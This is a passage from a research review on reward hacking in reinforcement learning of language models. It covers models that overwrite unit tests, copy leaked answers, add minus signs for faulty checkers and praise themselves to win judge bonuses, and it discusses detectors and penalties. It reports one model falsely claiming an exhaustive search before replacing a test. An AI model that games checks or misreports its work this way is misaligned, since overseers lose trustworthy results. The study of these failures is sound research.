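Wu and Tang's countermeasures produced models with a range of shortcut rates, so this formula can be compared with their results. One countermeasure steers the model's internal activity away from shortcuts while it writes its training answers. Another uses a second language model as a judge and penalizes the answers the judge flags. The other two, which they call Advantage Modification, reduce an answer's reward when the model's internal activity on that answer resembles its activity on text about taking shortcuts. One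 subtracts an amount, and the other scales the reward down. Each row is a separate training run with the loophole open, and the calculated value is in brackets.

| Countermeasure during training | Phi-4-mini, shortcut rate | Phi-4-mini, LeetCode accuracy | Llama, shortcut rate | Llama, LeetCode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% (0.0%) | 78.9% | 1.9% (1.4%) |
| Steering | 72.3% | 6.1% (4.2%) | 53.4% | 3.0% (3.2%) |
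| Subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% (5.4%) | 47.8% | 3.0% (3.5%) |
| Judge | 31.6% | 8.1% (10.4%) | 23.6% | 4.3% (5.2%) |
| Scaling down the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% (11.4%) | 15.1% | 5.1% (5.8%) |

The formula comes within 2.3 points for Phi-4-mini and within one point for Llama. The deficit on LeetCode is therefore about what one would expect if the models kept attempting the shortcut but lost no ability to solve problems honestly. But a real loss of skill could produce similar numbers, since the runs with the most shortcuts also had the least honest practice. Scoring only the answers that don't alter the tests would help separate these explanations, although those answers might come mainly from easy problems.

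The pattern across the three benchmarks also fits suppression better than erasure. Phi-4-mini scored 92% lower than the clean model on LeetCode, but only 16% lower on HumanEval and 8% lower on MBPP. A model that could no longer program would not solve 57% of HumanEval. HumanEval and MBPP exercises don't look much like the training prompts, so they may trigger the habit less often. But they are also easier, and a modest loss of ability would show up most on problems the model could barely solve before.

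### Qwen3-4B before and after training

An untrained baseline does exist for a different model with nearly the same loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda released their experiments in December 2025 and a workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, in 2026. They used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode turned off. They trained it by GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems and tested it on 113 others, sampling ten answers per test problem. They ran each main condition with three random seeds.

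Before training, the model solved about 12% of the test problems and almost never tried to replace the tests (0.09% of answers). After training in which it could replace the tests, it did so in about 93% of answers. In 79% of all answers, the code failed the genuine tests and earned a reward only because the model had replaced them. In the other 14%, the model also wrote a correct solution.

This second group gives a lower limit on how much skill remained. The researchers left the loophole open for this measurement but judged correctness by the original tests, which the model could not influence. At least 14% of the trained model's answers were correct, compared with about 12% for the untrained model. The remaining 7% of answers could raise the total to 21% at most. On average, the model had lost none of its measured ability to solve these problems, even though it attempted the shortcut almost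 every time. With 113 problems, the difference between 12% and 14% is too small to count as an improvement, and gains on some problems could have offset losses on others.

Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B, and their results support the same conclusion. After training with the loophole open, the model scored 11.5% on LeetCode when evaluated with the tests locked, close to the untrained score that Wong and colleagues found. When Wu and Tang scaled down the reward for suspected shortcuts during training, the model reached 20.1%. These figures suggest that the loophole kept Qwen3-4B from improving by roughly eight points but took away almost none of its original ability. However, the untrained score comes from a separate study, which used the same learning rate, number of steps and number of answers per step, but a different limit on answer length and perhaps different test problems.

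The formula that fitted Phi-4-mini and Llama fails for this model. Wu and Tang report no clean run for it, but working backwards from the 20.1% gives a clean accuracy of about 24.5%. At a shortcut rate of 79%, the model should solve about 5% of problems with the tests locked, but it solved more than twice as many. The larger Qwen3-8B also exceeded its predicted accuracy, solving 14.0% rather than 7%. Wong and colleagues observed that the Qwen models often write a working solution in the same answer as the replacement tests, which is a likely reason for the higher scores. Phi-4-mini and Llama apparently did this less.

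Some evidence suggests that the model would eventually stop writing correct solutions. Late in some runs, Wong and colleagues saw answers with both a correct solution and replacement tests give way to answers with replacement tests alone, which they describe as the model "un-learning to give a correct response". Once the tests are replaced, the reward no longer depends on whether the program works, so nothing in training maintains the solution's quality. The decline could reflect a loss of either skill or effort. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a coding environment for the same model with 400 training steps instead of 200, which would give any such decline more time to appear. It also requires that performance be able to rise under training when the loophole is absent. Otherwise, no study could detect whether the loophole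 had prevented improvement.

Wong and colleagues also tried two other loopholes, in which the prompt displayed some of the tests and the model could alter them. Both seemed to reduce accuracy drastically on problems without a loophole. They ran each only once, so these results are tentative, but they suggest that the finding for the main loophole may not carry over even to similar ones.

### How scarce honest reward helps the shortcut

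Wu and Tang found that both of their models went through three phases, which recurred with five random seeds. In about the first ten steps, the models replaced the tests in many of their answers, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote plausible tests with definite expected results that their own programs could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then returned to replacing the tests, this time with versions that could not fail, and this strategy dominated the rest of training.

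They argue that the models returned to the shortcut because too few honest solutions were earning reward, and they tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly to the end of training, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still switched to the shortcut. Second, they kept the easier problems but limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256 answers. Lowering the cap shortened the honest phase in both models, and the shortcut took over sooner.

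The cap is informative because it reduces the training signal for honest solving while leaving the difficulty of the problems unchanged. It limits how many correct answers count without changing the reward for each one. The results support the view that the two strategies compete to be reinforced, which the two-strategy model of gradient starvation also assumes. They don't test the model's other claim, that a successful shortcut holds back the skill. To test that, Wu and Tang would have to follow each capped run by measuring accuracy with the tests locked, and repeat the caps in clean training to see how much improvement the cap itself prevents.

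The experiment by Wong and colleagues contradicts the simple two-strategy model. Qwen3-4B's honest success rate (q) on the training problems started at about 20%, so the predicted threshold for the shortcut to gain ground, q(1 − q), was 16%. Qwen3-4B attempted the shortcut in only 0.09% of answers, or about once every four training steps, yet the shortcut took over within 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure.

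Averaging over problems hides the effect of the hardest ones. On a problem that the model never solves, q and the threshold are both zero. A single successful shortcut is then the only well-rewarded answer in its group of sixteen, so it gets a very large advantage. The resulting update can make the same shortcut more likely on every other problem. Hard problems therefore promote the shortcut even if the model solves a fair number of easier ones. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that Phi-4-mini did not adopt the shortcut on an easier problem set.

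### What happens when the shortcut stops paying

When Wu and Tang scaled down the reward for suspected shortcuts, Phi-4-mini reached 12.0% on LeetCode, 65.2% on HumanEval and 51.0% on MBPP, all within about three points of clean RL. Llama came within two points on all three. The loophole was still open in these runs, so its presence alone did not prevent the models from acquiring or keeping the skill. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depended on whether training reinforced the use of the loophole.

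Wu and Tang describe this as recovering coding performance, but each penalized model started from the original weights. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can prevent most of the deficit. They did not test whether a model that had already fallen to 1.2% would recover.

Wong and colleagues found much the same with a detector that compared each answer with the genuine tests and so never made a mistake. Qwen3-4B became at least as accurate as it did in clean RL, whether they penalized the answers the detector caught or left them out of the update. In the first version of the study, it became significantly more accurate than in clean RL, which surprised them. In the workshop version, they claim only comparable performance for their best interventions.

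Less accurate detectors did more harm to coding ability. When a detector wrongly flags a good program, penalizing the program makes the model less likely to write sound code, whereas omitting it only loses a training example. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with omission scored 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This modestly supports the idea that negative advantages on sound work can weaken a skill, a question the theory of GRPO leaves open, although the sound work here was wrongly flagged code, not honest attempts that had failed. Hu, Ward and colleagues, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead localize the unwanted behaviour inside the model so that they can remove it.

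### Concept directions inside the models

Wu and Tang's penalty relies on what they call a concept direction. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair expressed an intention to take a shortcut, and the other expressed an intention to do the job properly. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each sentence, in layers 60–75% of the way through the network, and averaged the difference in activity between the two sentences over 60 of the pairs. This average, a list of numbers, is the concept direction. It ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs. They built similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

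Activity during training answers that replaced the tests pointed much further along the shortcut direction than activity during other answers. Given one answer of each kind, the score ranked them correctly about 97% of the time, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance. (For the penalty, the paper describes taking the score from the end of the prompt. All answers in a group share the same prompt, so it presumably means the end of the answer.)

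They then recomputed the directions from the clean-RL model and the loophole-trained model, and compared them with the original model's. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when perpendicular, was at least 0.99 in every case. The original directions therefore remained usable as detectors throughout training.

This is not evidence that the coding skill survived, because the sentences describe attitudes to work, which a model can distinguish however well or badly it programs. The clean Phi-4-mini and the loophole-trained one also both passed the 0.99 mark, although their LeetCode scores differed by 14 points. A measurement relevant to the skill would check whether information a programmer needs remained readable after the loophole training, such as whether a given program is correct or what value a variable holds after a loop.

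### Earlier training that primes the shortcut

The models in these experiments found the loophole through RL alone. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied whether earlier supervised training can make a model more likely to find such a loophole during RL. They used the Countdown number game, in which a player combines a set of numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem or by altering either the test or the problem. The researchers also checked each answer against the original problem, but training never used this "true reward".

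Only two of the eight models that went straight into RL, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, although they could have cheated throughout. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2%, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find a solution. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first, but during RL the share of answers in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated increased to 80–90%. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

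To test whether the smaller models had seen too few examples of cheating, the researchers fixed the supervised dataset at 2,000 solutions and varied the proportion that cheated. Cheating generally began earlier with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80% of its answers at all three proportions. The supervised examples also affected how the models cheated. The primed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct altered the test almost every time, as in its examples, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

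In the two models that learned to cheat without priming, the true reward stopped rising when cheating rose sharply, while in the primed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it fell. Khalifa and colleagues call this unlearning and conclude that the shortcut "displaces genuine reasoning". But they measured the true reward with the loophole still open, so it would fall as cheating spread even if the models could still solve the problems honestly. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers, so at most 4% could be honest successes.

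In one printed answer, the primed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. It writes that it has tried several combinations and that an exhaustive search has failed, then replaces the test. Its reasoning contains no such search, and a solution exists: 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. The model may have lost the ability to find a solution, may never have had it, or may have stopped early because replacing the test was easier. Running the same trained model on problems with a locked test, with an instruction that only a valid solution counts, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

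The researchers came closer to this test when they used inoculation prompting, the method already described for restaurant reviews, and instructed the models to exploit the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the true reward dropped early in training and then partly recovered. The shortcut appears to have formed alongside the coding skill and to depend on the instruction, but the recovery was incomplete, so the model may have lost some skill or missed some improvement.

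Removing the cheating examples before supervised training worked best. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then went through the same RL with the loophole open, it hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems. Penalizing detected cheating also allowed the true reward to keep rising. Forbidding the model to alter the test in the training prompts was less successful. Both a mild prohibition and a stricter one suppressed cheating, but the mild one left the true reward near 40% and the stricter one reduced it to zero. Evidently, a model that doesn't take the shortcut may still fail to solve the problems honestly, and a low score under a prompt that forbids cheating doesn't prove that the shortcut erased the skill.

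The habit also spread to other programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues trained three models with RL on Countdown, then gave them HumanEval problems with a few of the tests visible. They measured what share of the solutions that passed those tests had been written just to match them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41%, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 3% to 38%. Such solutions fail the hidden tests even if the model could have written a proper one. The same habit may explain some of Phi-4-mini's deficit on HumanEval, although Khalifa and colleagues' prompts closely resembled their training environment, which would have made the habit more likely to carry over.

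## Answer hints, format rewards and rubric rewards

When the prompt reveals a numerical answer, a model can earn full reward by copying it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) trained models on such prompts, and also with faulty checkers that accepted certain wrong answers.

### Answers disguised as problem numbers

Wang and colleagues put the correct answer in front of each of 24,379 difficult maths problems, where it looked like the problem's number. One prompt begins "24. Among all triangles formed by any three vertices of a cube", and the expected answer is 24. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For each task, they first trained a clean-RL model, then trained another with the loophole until its reward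 exceeded the clean model's. Zhang and colleagues later disguised the answer in the same way for their index-number experiment.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an answer came from the hint by replacing the correct number with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. They call this a stricter test than removing the number. After training with hints, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did well when the number was correct but failed when it was wrong or missing.

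Giving a model a wrong hint is a strict test of whether it depends on the hint, while removing the hint is a better test of whether it can still do the maths. When the hint is wrong, the model can succeed only by ignoring a number that training rewarded it for copying. Without a hint, it can fall back on solving the problem. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems without a hint, but copies the hint 90% of the time when there is one. With wrong hints it would score only 4%, although its skill is intact.

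In one programming example, the prompt asked for a function that finds the next larger number with the same digits, but gave a wrong hint, the solution to a different exercise. A trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct model described how to rearrange the digits, then submitted the function for the other exercise. We can't tell from this example whether the model could have written the correct function.

Copying can't explain why the model fails when the number is missing. But Wang and colleagues compare the hinted model with the clean-RL model, not with the untrained one, so the hinted model could be doing worse because it missed the improvement from clean RL, because it lost skill, or both. They also chose hard problems. If the untrained model solved few of them, the hinted model could fail most of them without having lost any skill.

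The hinted model's failure on the cube problem doesn't look like a lost skill. Without the 24 in front, the model subtracts 8 equilateral triangles from a total of 56 and answers 48. The expected answer of 24 counts only triangles with three different side lengths, but 48 is correct if "irregular" means "not equilateral". The model's explanation of where the 8 comes from is muddled, but its response is still an attempt to solve the problem.

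Another example suggests how hints could make the skill worse. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange seven books under certain conditions, and the prompt includes the correct answer, 48. The model writes "2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48", but that product is 96, and the last factor should be 2. Without the hint, this mistake would probably have led to a wrong answer and no reward. With the hint, the answer earns full reward, and the update makes the faulty working more likely along with the answer. Repeated updates like this could make the model's reasoning worse, although this is an inference from the update rule and one printed answer.

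### A minus sign in front of the answer

One faulty checker accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. Some models learned to keep their reasoning unchanged and add a minus sign to the final answer. An ordinary checker marks nearly all such answers wrong, even when the digits are right, so measured accuracy could collapse without the models losing the ability to solve the problems.

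Ignoring the sign when scoring would show how many of the answers were otherwise correct, but some would still be wrong. For example, one model trained with this checker calculated 115,200 arrangements for the book problem and submitted −115,200.

For programming tasks, the equivalent checker passed any program that contained the word "else". Qwen2.5-1.5B then began writing code without reasoning first. If such a model scores badly with a proper checker, researchers would have to make it reason again before concluding that it can no longer program.

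### Reasoning effort, length and KL divergence

The hinted maths models still wrote plausible reasoning, so Wang and colleagues wanted to measure whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut a solution off at several points, made the model answer immediately, and averaged the reward over five attempts. Their measure, TRACE, is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. A model that copies a hint can earn the reward from the start, which gives a larger area than for a model that has to work the problem out and earns the reward only near the end.

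The TRACE score rose sharply when the hinted model began to copy, but stayed flat in the clean-RL model. This shows that the hinted model no longer needed its reasoning on hinted problems, not that it had lost the ability to reason to an answer.

KL divergence from the original model rose in parallel in both models, and the length of their reasoning changed similarly. The similar lengths make it less likely that the hinted maths model failed merely because it had learned to write short answers, although it might still write less when the hint is missing. The similar KL divergence means that KL alone could not have predicted which model would fail without the hint. This doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which related KL to forgetting on unrelated tasks.

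Wang and colleagues also varied how much work the hint required. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they replaced a number such as 12 with a calculation of up to three operations, such as 3 × 3 + 3. The model took longer to learn to use harder hints, but its reward eventually came close to the maximum with every version. Wang and colleagues used these runs to study how well another model could detect the copying. Measuring each trained model's accuracy without the hint would also test the capacity account, which predicts that more complex shortcuts cause more damage.

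### Does it help to mix in ordinary problems?

In the main experiments, every training problem had the loophole. In a second design, Wang and colleagues put hints in only about 25% of the maths problems, all from the Olympiad part of the dataset. In another run, they used the faulty checker for 50% of the problems and reworded their instructions.

If a model copies the answer 95% of the time when it sees a hint, the two-strategy model of starvation predicts that the skill keeps 5% of its normal training signal when every problem has a hint, and 76% when a quarter do. A model trained on the mixture should therefore improve almost as much as the clean-RL model.

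The results support part of this prediction. Models learned the shortcut from the mixed data, and their correct answers separated into two groups by TRACE score. Answers that depended on a loophole could earn the reward early in the reasoning, while the others still needed most of it. The models had apparently learned to copy alongside their existing way of solving problems, as in a parallel shortcut.

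Wang and colleagues used this design to test how well TRACE detects hacked answers, and reported detection scores instead of accuracy on the ordinary problems. So the results don't show whether the mixture preserved the whole skill, or whether the model improved as much as it would have in clean RL. Wang and colleagues also took models trained with hints on every problem, tested them on a version of the test set without hints, and counted correct answers as honest. Even these models apparently kept some ability to solve problems.

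Every Olympiad problem in training came with its answer, so the model never practiced solving that kind of problem without a hint, and could have become worse at it while improving on the others. Testing the model on Olympiad problems without hints would show whether practice on other problems is enough to prevent this. A better design would put hints on a random quarter of the problems from every source.

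### Partial solutions as hints

Hints don't always harm unaided performance. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already specialized in mathematical reasoning, on hard problems that came with the first part of a solution. The model had to finish the solution and earned a reward only if the final answer was correct. The prompts revealed 50% of each solution for 100 GRPO steps and 25% for the next 1,900.

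The team then tested the model without hints on five sets of competition problems, sampling 32 answers per problem. They also tested the untrained model and a control trained on the same problems without hints.

| Training | Steps | Average accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.14% |
| RL without hints | 2,000 | 60.44% |
| RL with hints (50%, then 25%) | 1,100 | 61.05% |
| RL with hints (50%, then 25%) | 2,000 | 63.26% |
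| RL with 50% hints throughout | 2,000 | 60.26% |

These figures show no sign that the hinted model lost skill or missed improvement. It finished 10.1 points above the untrained model and 2.8 above the control. It beat the control by 2.3 to 3.4 points on each of the five sets. Some of the sets are small (each of the two AIME contests has 30 problems), so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

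Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains of 20 released RL models, including QuestA, into three sources: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. For QuestA, the third source contributed at most 1.8 points, after subtracting the problems that only the original model could solve. QuestA's partial solutions therefore seem mainly to have made an existing skill more reliable.

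The benefit may not extend to other subjects. In a small experiment, Yang trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems and supplied the physical set-up in five different ways. None of the five clearly improved performance on new problems compared with ordinary RL.

### When a hint replaces the reasoning

A partial solution makes a hard problem easier but still requires the model to reason, so it can create a training signal where there was none. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time. A group of 16 answers then has only a 15% chance of containing a right one, so most groups provide no training signal. If a partial solution raises the success rate to 30%, almost every group contains both right and wrong answers. In the right answers, the model completed the remaining steps properly, and GRPO makes those steps more likely.

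If the hint is the answer itself, the signal soon disappears again, and success no longer depends on sound steps.

To avoid hints that gave away too much, QuestA discarded problems that became easy with a hint. Before training, the model solved 25% of the 26,000 candidate problems in all eight attempts. With half of the solution in the prompt, that rose to 68%. QuestA kept only hinted problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts, which excluded most of those where the hint left little to solve.

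The amount of hinting still matters. When the hints stayed at 50% throughout training, the model did about as well without them as a control trained without hints. It beat the control only when the hints shrank during training. One explanation is that a model that always receives the first half of a solution gets no practice at starting one. It still improved over the untrained model, so practice on second halves did carry over to whole problems.

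QuestA and the experiment with disguised answers also differ in model, algorithm, problem set and permitted length of reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the type of hint. A direct test would use a single model and vary the hints from none of the solution to all of it, including the answer. If the explanation above is right, accuracy without hints should rise as the hints reveal more, then fall once they allow the model to skip the reasoning.

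Such a test would also need to control for difficulty. Li, Lin and colleagues trained the same model for 1,000 steps on about 4,000 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. At large k, its pass@k fell below the original model's, even though nothing in the prompts revealed the answers. A leaked answer makes every problem easy, so part of any drop in pass@k after training with hints could occur just because the problems were easy.

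### Rewarding only the format

In the experiments with hints, a model could always earn the reward by solving the problem. A small open experiment on GRPO used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and school maths problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and put its final answer inside answer tags. In one run, the reward depended only on whether the tags were there, so a correct answer earned nothing extra. Two other runs rewarded accuracy, alone or in combination with format.

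| Reward | Format compliance, start → end | Accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% accuracy, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Each run used 100 training problems and a single random seed. The starting accuracies differ by three points because the format run used different hardware, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The 20-point fall is far larger, and it is measured from the model's score before training, so a failure to improve can't explain it.

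The third run makes it unlikely that the small model lacked the capacity to both use the tags and do the maths. It learned to use the tags in 84% of its answers while its accuracy rose almost as much as with the accuracy reward alone. A more likely explanation is that training on the format reward did nothing to preserve its maths ability.

Accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 after 20 steps, while the model was still learning the format. So the fall also can't be due to the lack of training signal that came later, once nearly every answer had the tags. The updates that taught the model to use the tags must have lowered accuracy as a side effect. Rewards that ignore correctness don't always lower accuracy, since some models improve at maths even with random rewards.

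Misreading the answers is a possible cause, but probably a minor one. Accuracy was measured by taking the last number in each response as the answer. In a check on 500 responses, where another language model identified the intended answer, this method had 96% precision and 91% recall. Those responses came from the initial set-up, so the check doesn't directly cover the format-trained model, whose answers may have been quite different.

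Shortened answers are a more plausible explanation. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, and one that reached the limit before the closing tag would earn no reward, so the safest approach was to write little and close the tags early. The prompt also contained "42" inside tags as an example, which the model could have repeated. The published figures don't include answer lengths or sample answers for this run, so neither possibility can be confirmed.

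If the model had stopped working through problems, "suppression" would be the right term. One could test this by giving the model the first lines of a worked solution to continue, or by switching to the combined reward and counting the training steps until accuracy returned. It would also help to run the untrained model with an instruction to give only the final answer. If that model's accuracy was also about 2.5%, the format-trained model might have lost only the habit of writing out its working.

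### Planted preferences in a judge

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often have a second language model score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in such a judge by adding 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score if the answer had a particular feature. The feature was a specific word, a particular layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself.

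They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. They tested those six models, the original model and a clean-RL control for each dataset. The tests were a benchmark from the training domain (IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health) and two general benchmarks, Arena-Hard and WritingBench.

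| Training data | Planted preference | In-domain score | Compared with untrained | Compared with clean RL | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained model | 31.7 (instructions), 42.8 (health) | | | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Instructions | None (clean RL) | 33.3 | +1.6 | | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instructions | Specific word | 27.3 | −4.4 | −6.0 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Layout | 27.3 | −4.4 | −6.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
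| Instructions | Self-praise | 23.7 | −8.0 | −9.6 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Health | None (clean RL) | 47.4 | +4.6 | | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Health | Specific word | 44.4 | +1.6 | −3.0 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Health | Blessing | 43.2 | +0.4 | −4.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 36.1 | −6.7 | −11.3 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

All six models scored lower in their own domain than the clean-RL control, but only four scored lower than the untrained model. The health models that learned to use a specific word or a blessing missed some of the control's improvement but did not score below the untrained model. The two that learned to praise themselves fell furthest below it. Each row describes one model, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

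Starvation can't explain a fall below the untrained score. It should also be weak here because the bonus was added to the rubric score, so a better answer still earned a higher reward, with or without the planted feature. Interference, or a habit that lowers the score directly, fits the results better. For example, IFBench automatically checks whether an answer obeys exact constraints. If a prompt limits the number of sentences, an extra sentence of self-praise can make the answer fail even if the model understood the instruction. Rescoring the answers without the praise would show how much of the loss comes from this.

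Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how often each feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Answers with self-praise were less likely to be good, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, while the other features had ratios between 0.86 and 1.09. The researchers use this to explain why the models took longest to discover self-praise, at more than 450 steps. Self-praise also did the most damage, possibly because learning it pushes a model towards its worse answers. This would support the idea that the shortcut interferes with the task, but with six runs the pattern could be a coincidence.

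The general benchmarks give mixed evidence of how far the damage spreads. Most of the hacked models scored within two points of the untrained model on Arena-Hard, but this may not mean that the damage stayed within the training domain. Another language model compares the answers on this benchmark, and the researchers suspect that it rewards some of the same features as the planted judge, so a stable score could hide a drop in quality. Counting how often these features appear in the Arena-Hard answers would help to tell whether the hacked models had stopped producing them or were gaining points from them.

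On WritingBench, all six models scored below the untrained model. The health models that learned a specific word or a blessing fell from 4.5 to 4.0, but their clean-RL control fell to 4.1, so most of the drop also occurred without the shortcut. The instruction-trained models fell to 3.9–4.0, while their control stayed at 4.4. In these runs at least, the shortcut seems to have done harm beyond the benchmark for the trained task, although writing prompts also contain instructions and so may resemble the training task.

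## Random and incorrect rewards: memorized answers in place of reasoning

RL can raise a model's score even when no strategy earns more reward than any other. In the best-known case, reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for mathematics, with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned to each answer at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checks, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. The survey also reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

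If four of eight answers randomly receive a reward, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. Because the rewards are random, GRPO penalizes correct solutions as often as wrong ones. Over many groups, these updates should roughly cancel, and the model should drift in no consistent direction.

Incorrect rewards, unlike random ones, depend on the answer. In one version, an answer earns the reward only if it matches a particular wrong answer that the model often gives. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains on MATH-500 with both random and incorrect rewards. The same training did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse, and it hardly helped an instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model.

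Random and incorrect rewards give the model no information about how to solve a problem, so the gains probably come from something it could already do. If it is recalling answers it saw in pretraining, its score could rise even though it has stopped using a reasoning skill.

### The starting score

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chat models expect a template, a fixed set of markers around the user's message and the reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, trained before any such template was introduced, and Wu and colleagues found that adding the template made it much less accurate. RL training largely restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

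To that extent, the template had suppressed an existing skill and RL restored it. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was recalling memorized answers, but getting used to the template would help just as much if the model were reasoning.

Oertell and colleagues (2025) attribute the reported gains to evaluation artifacts and details of the algorithm. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

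### Clipping

Shao and colleagues proposed that the gains come from clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. When the training program updates the model, it divides each token's current probability by its probability when the answer was sampled. If this ratio is above 1.2, the program ignores updates that would raise it further, and if it is below 0.8, the program ignores updates that would lower it further.

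With random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally common until a token reaches one of these limits. Above the upper limit, only downward pushes have an effect, and below the lower limit, only upward ones do. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pushes it back from each. A token that starts at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore only push it up, so habits that are already strong get stronger. Shao and colleagues suggest that for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this habit is reasoning in code.

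Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested whether the accuracy gains from random rewards depend on clipping. They trained the same model on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

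This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares only the sizes of the two terms, not their directions. Under random rewards the ordinary signal averages to zero, but a small bias that always points the same way can build up over many steps.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose *n* of *G* answers are right. Correct rewards would give the right answers a total reward, measured relative to the group's mean, of

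n(G − n) / G

With random rewards, the right answers lose this same amount on average. In a group of sixteen, the average loss is 4 if eight answers are right and 1.75 if fourteen are. The loss also varies less from group to group for the stronger model, which may explain why its training is steadier. But because the loss leaves the right answers with an average total of zero, the formula can explain why a strong model suffers less harm, but not why it improves.

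### Benchmark problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining (contamination). They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.60% of problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2.0% correctly.

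This is strong evidence that Qwen has memorized much of MATH-500. It also makes other results on that benchmark harder to interpret. For example, Fu and colleagues used MATH-500 and a smaller Qwen2.5 model to show that RL made a model less sensitive to useless facts, but some of that robustness could come from recognizing the problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

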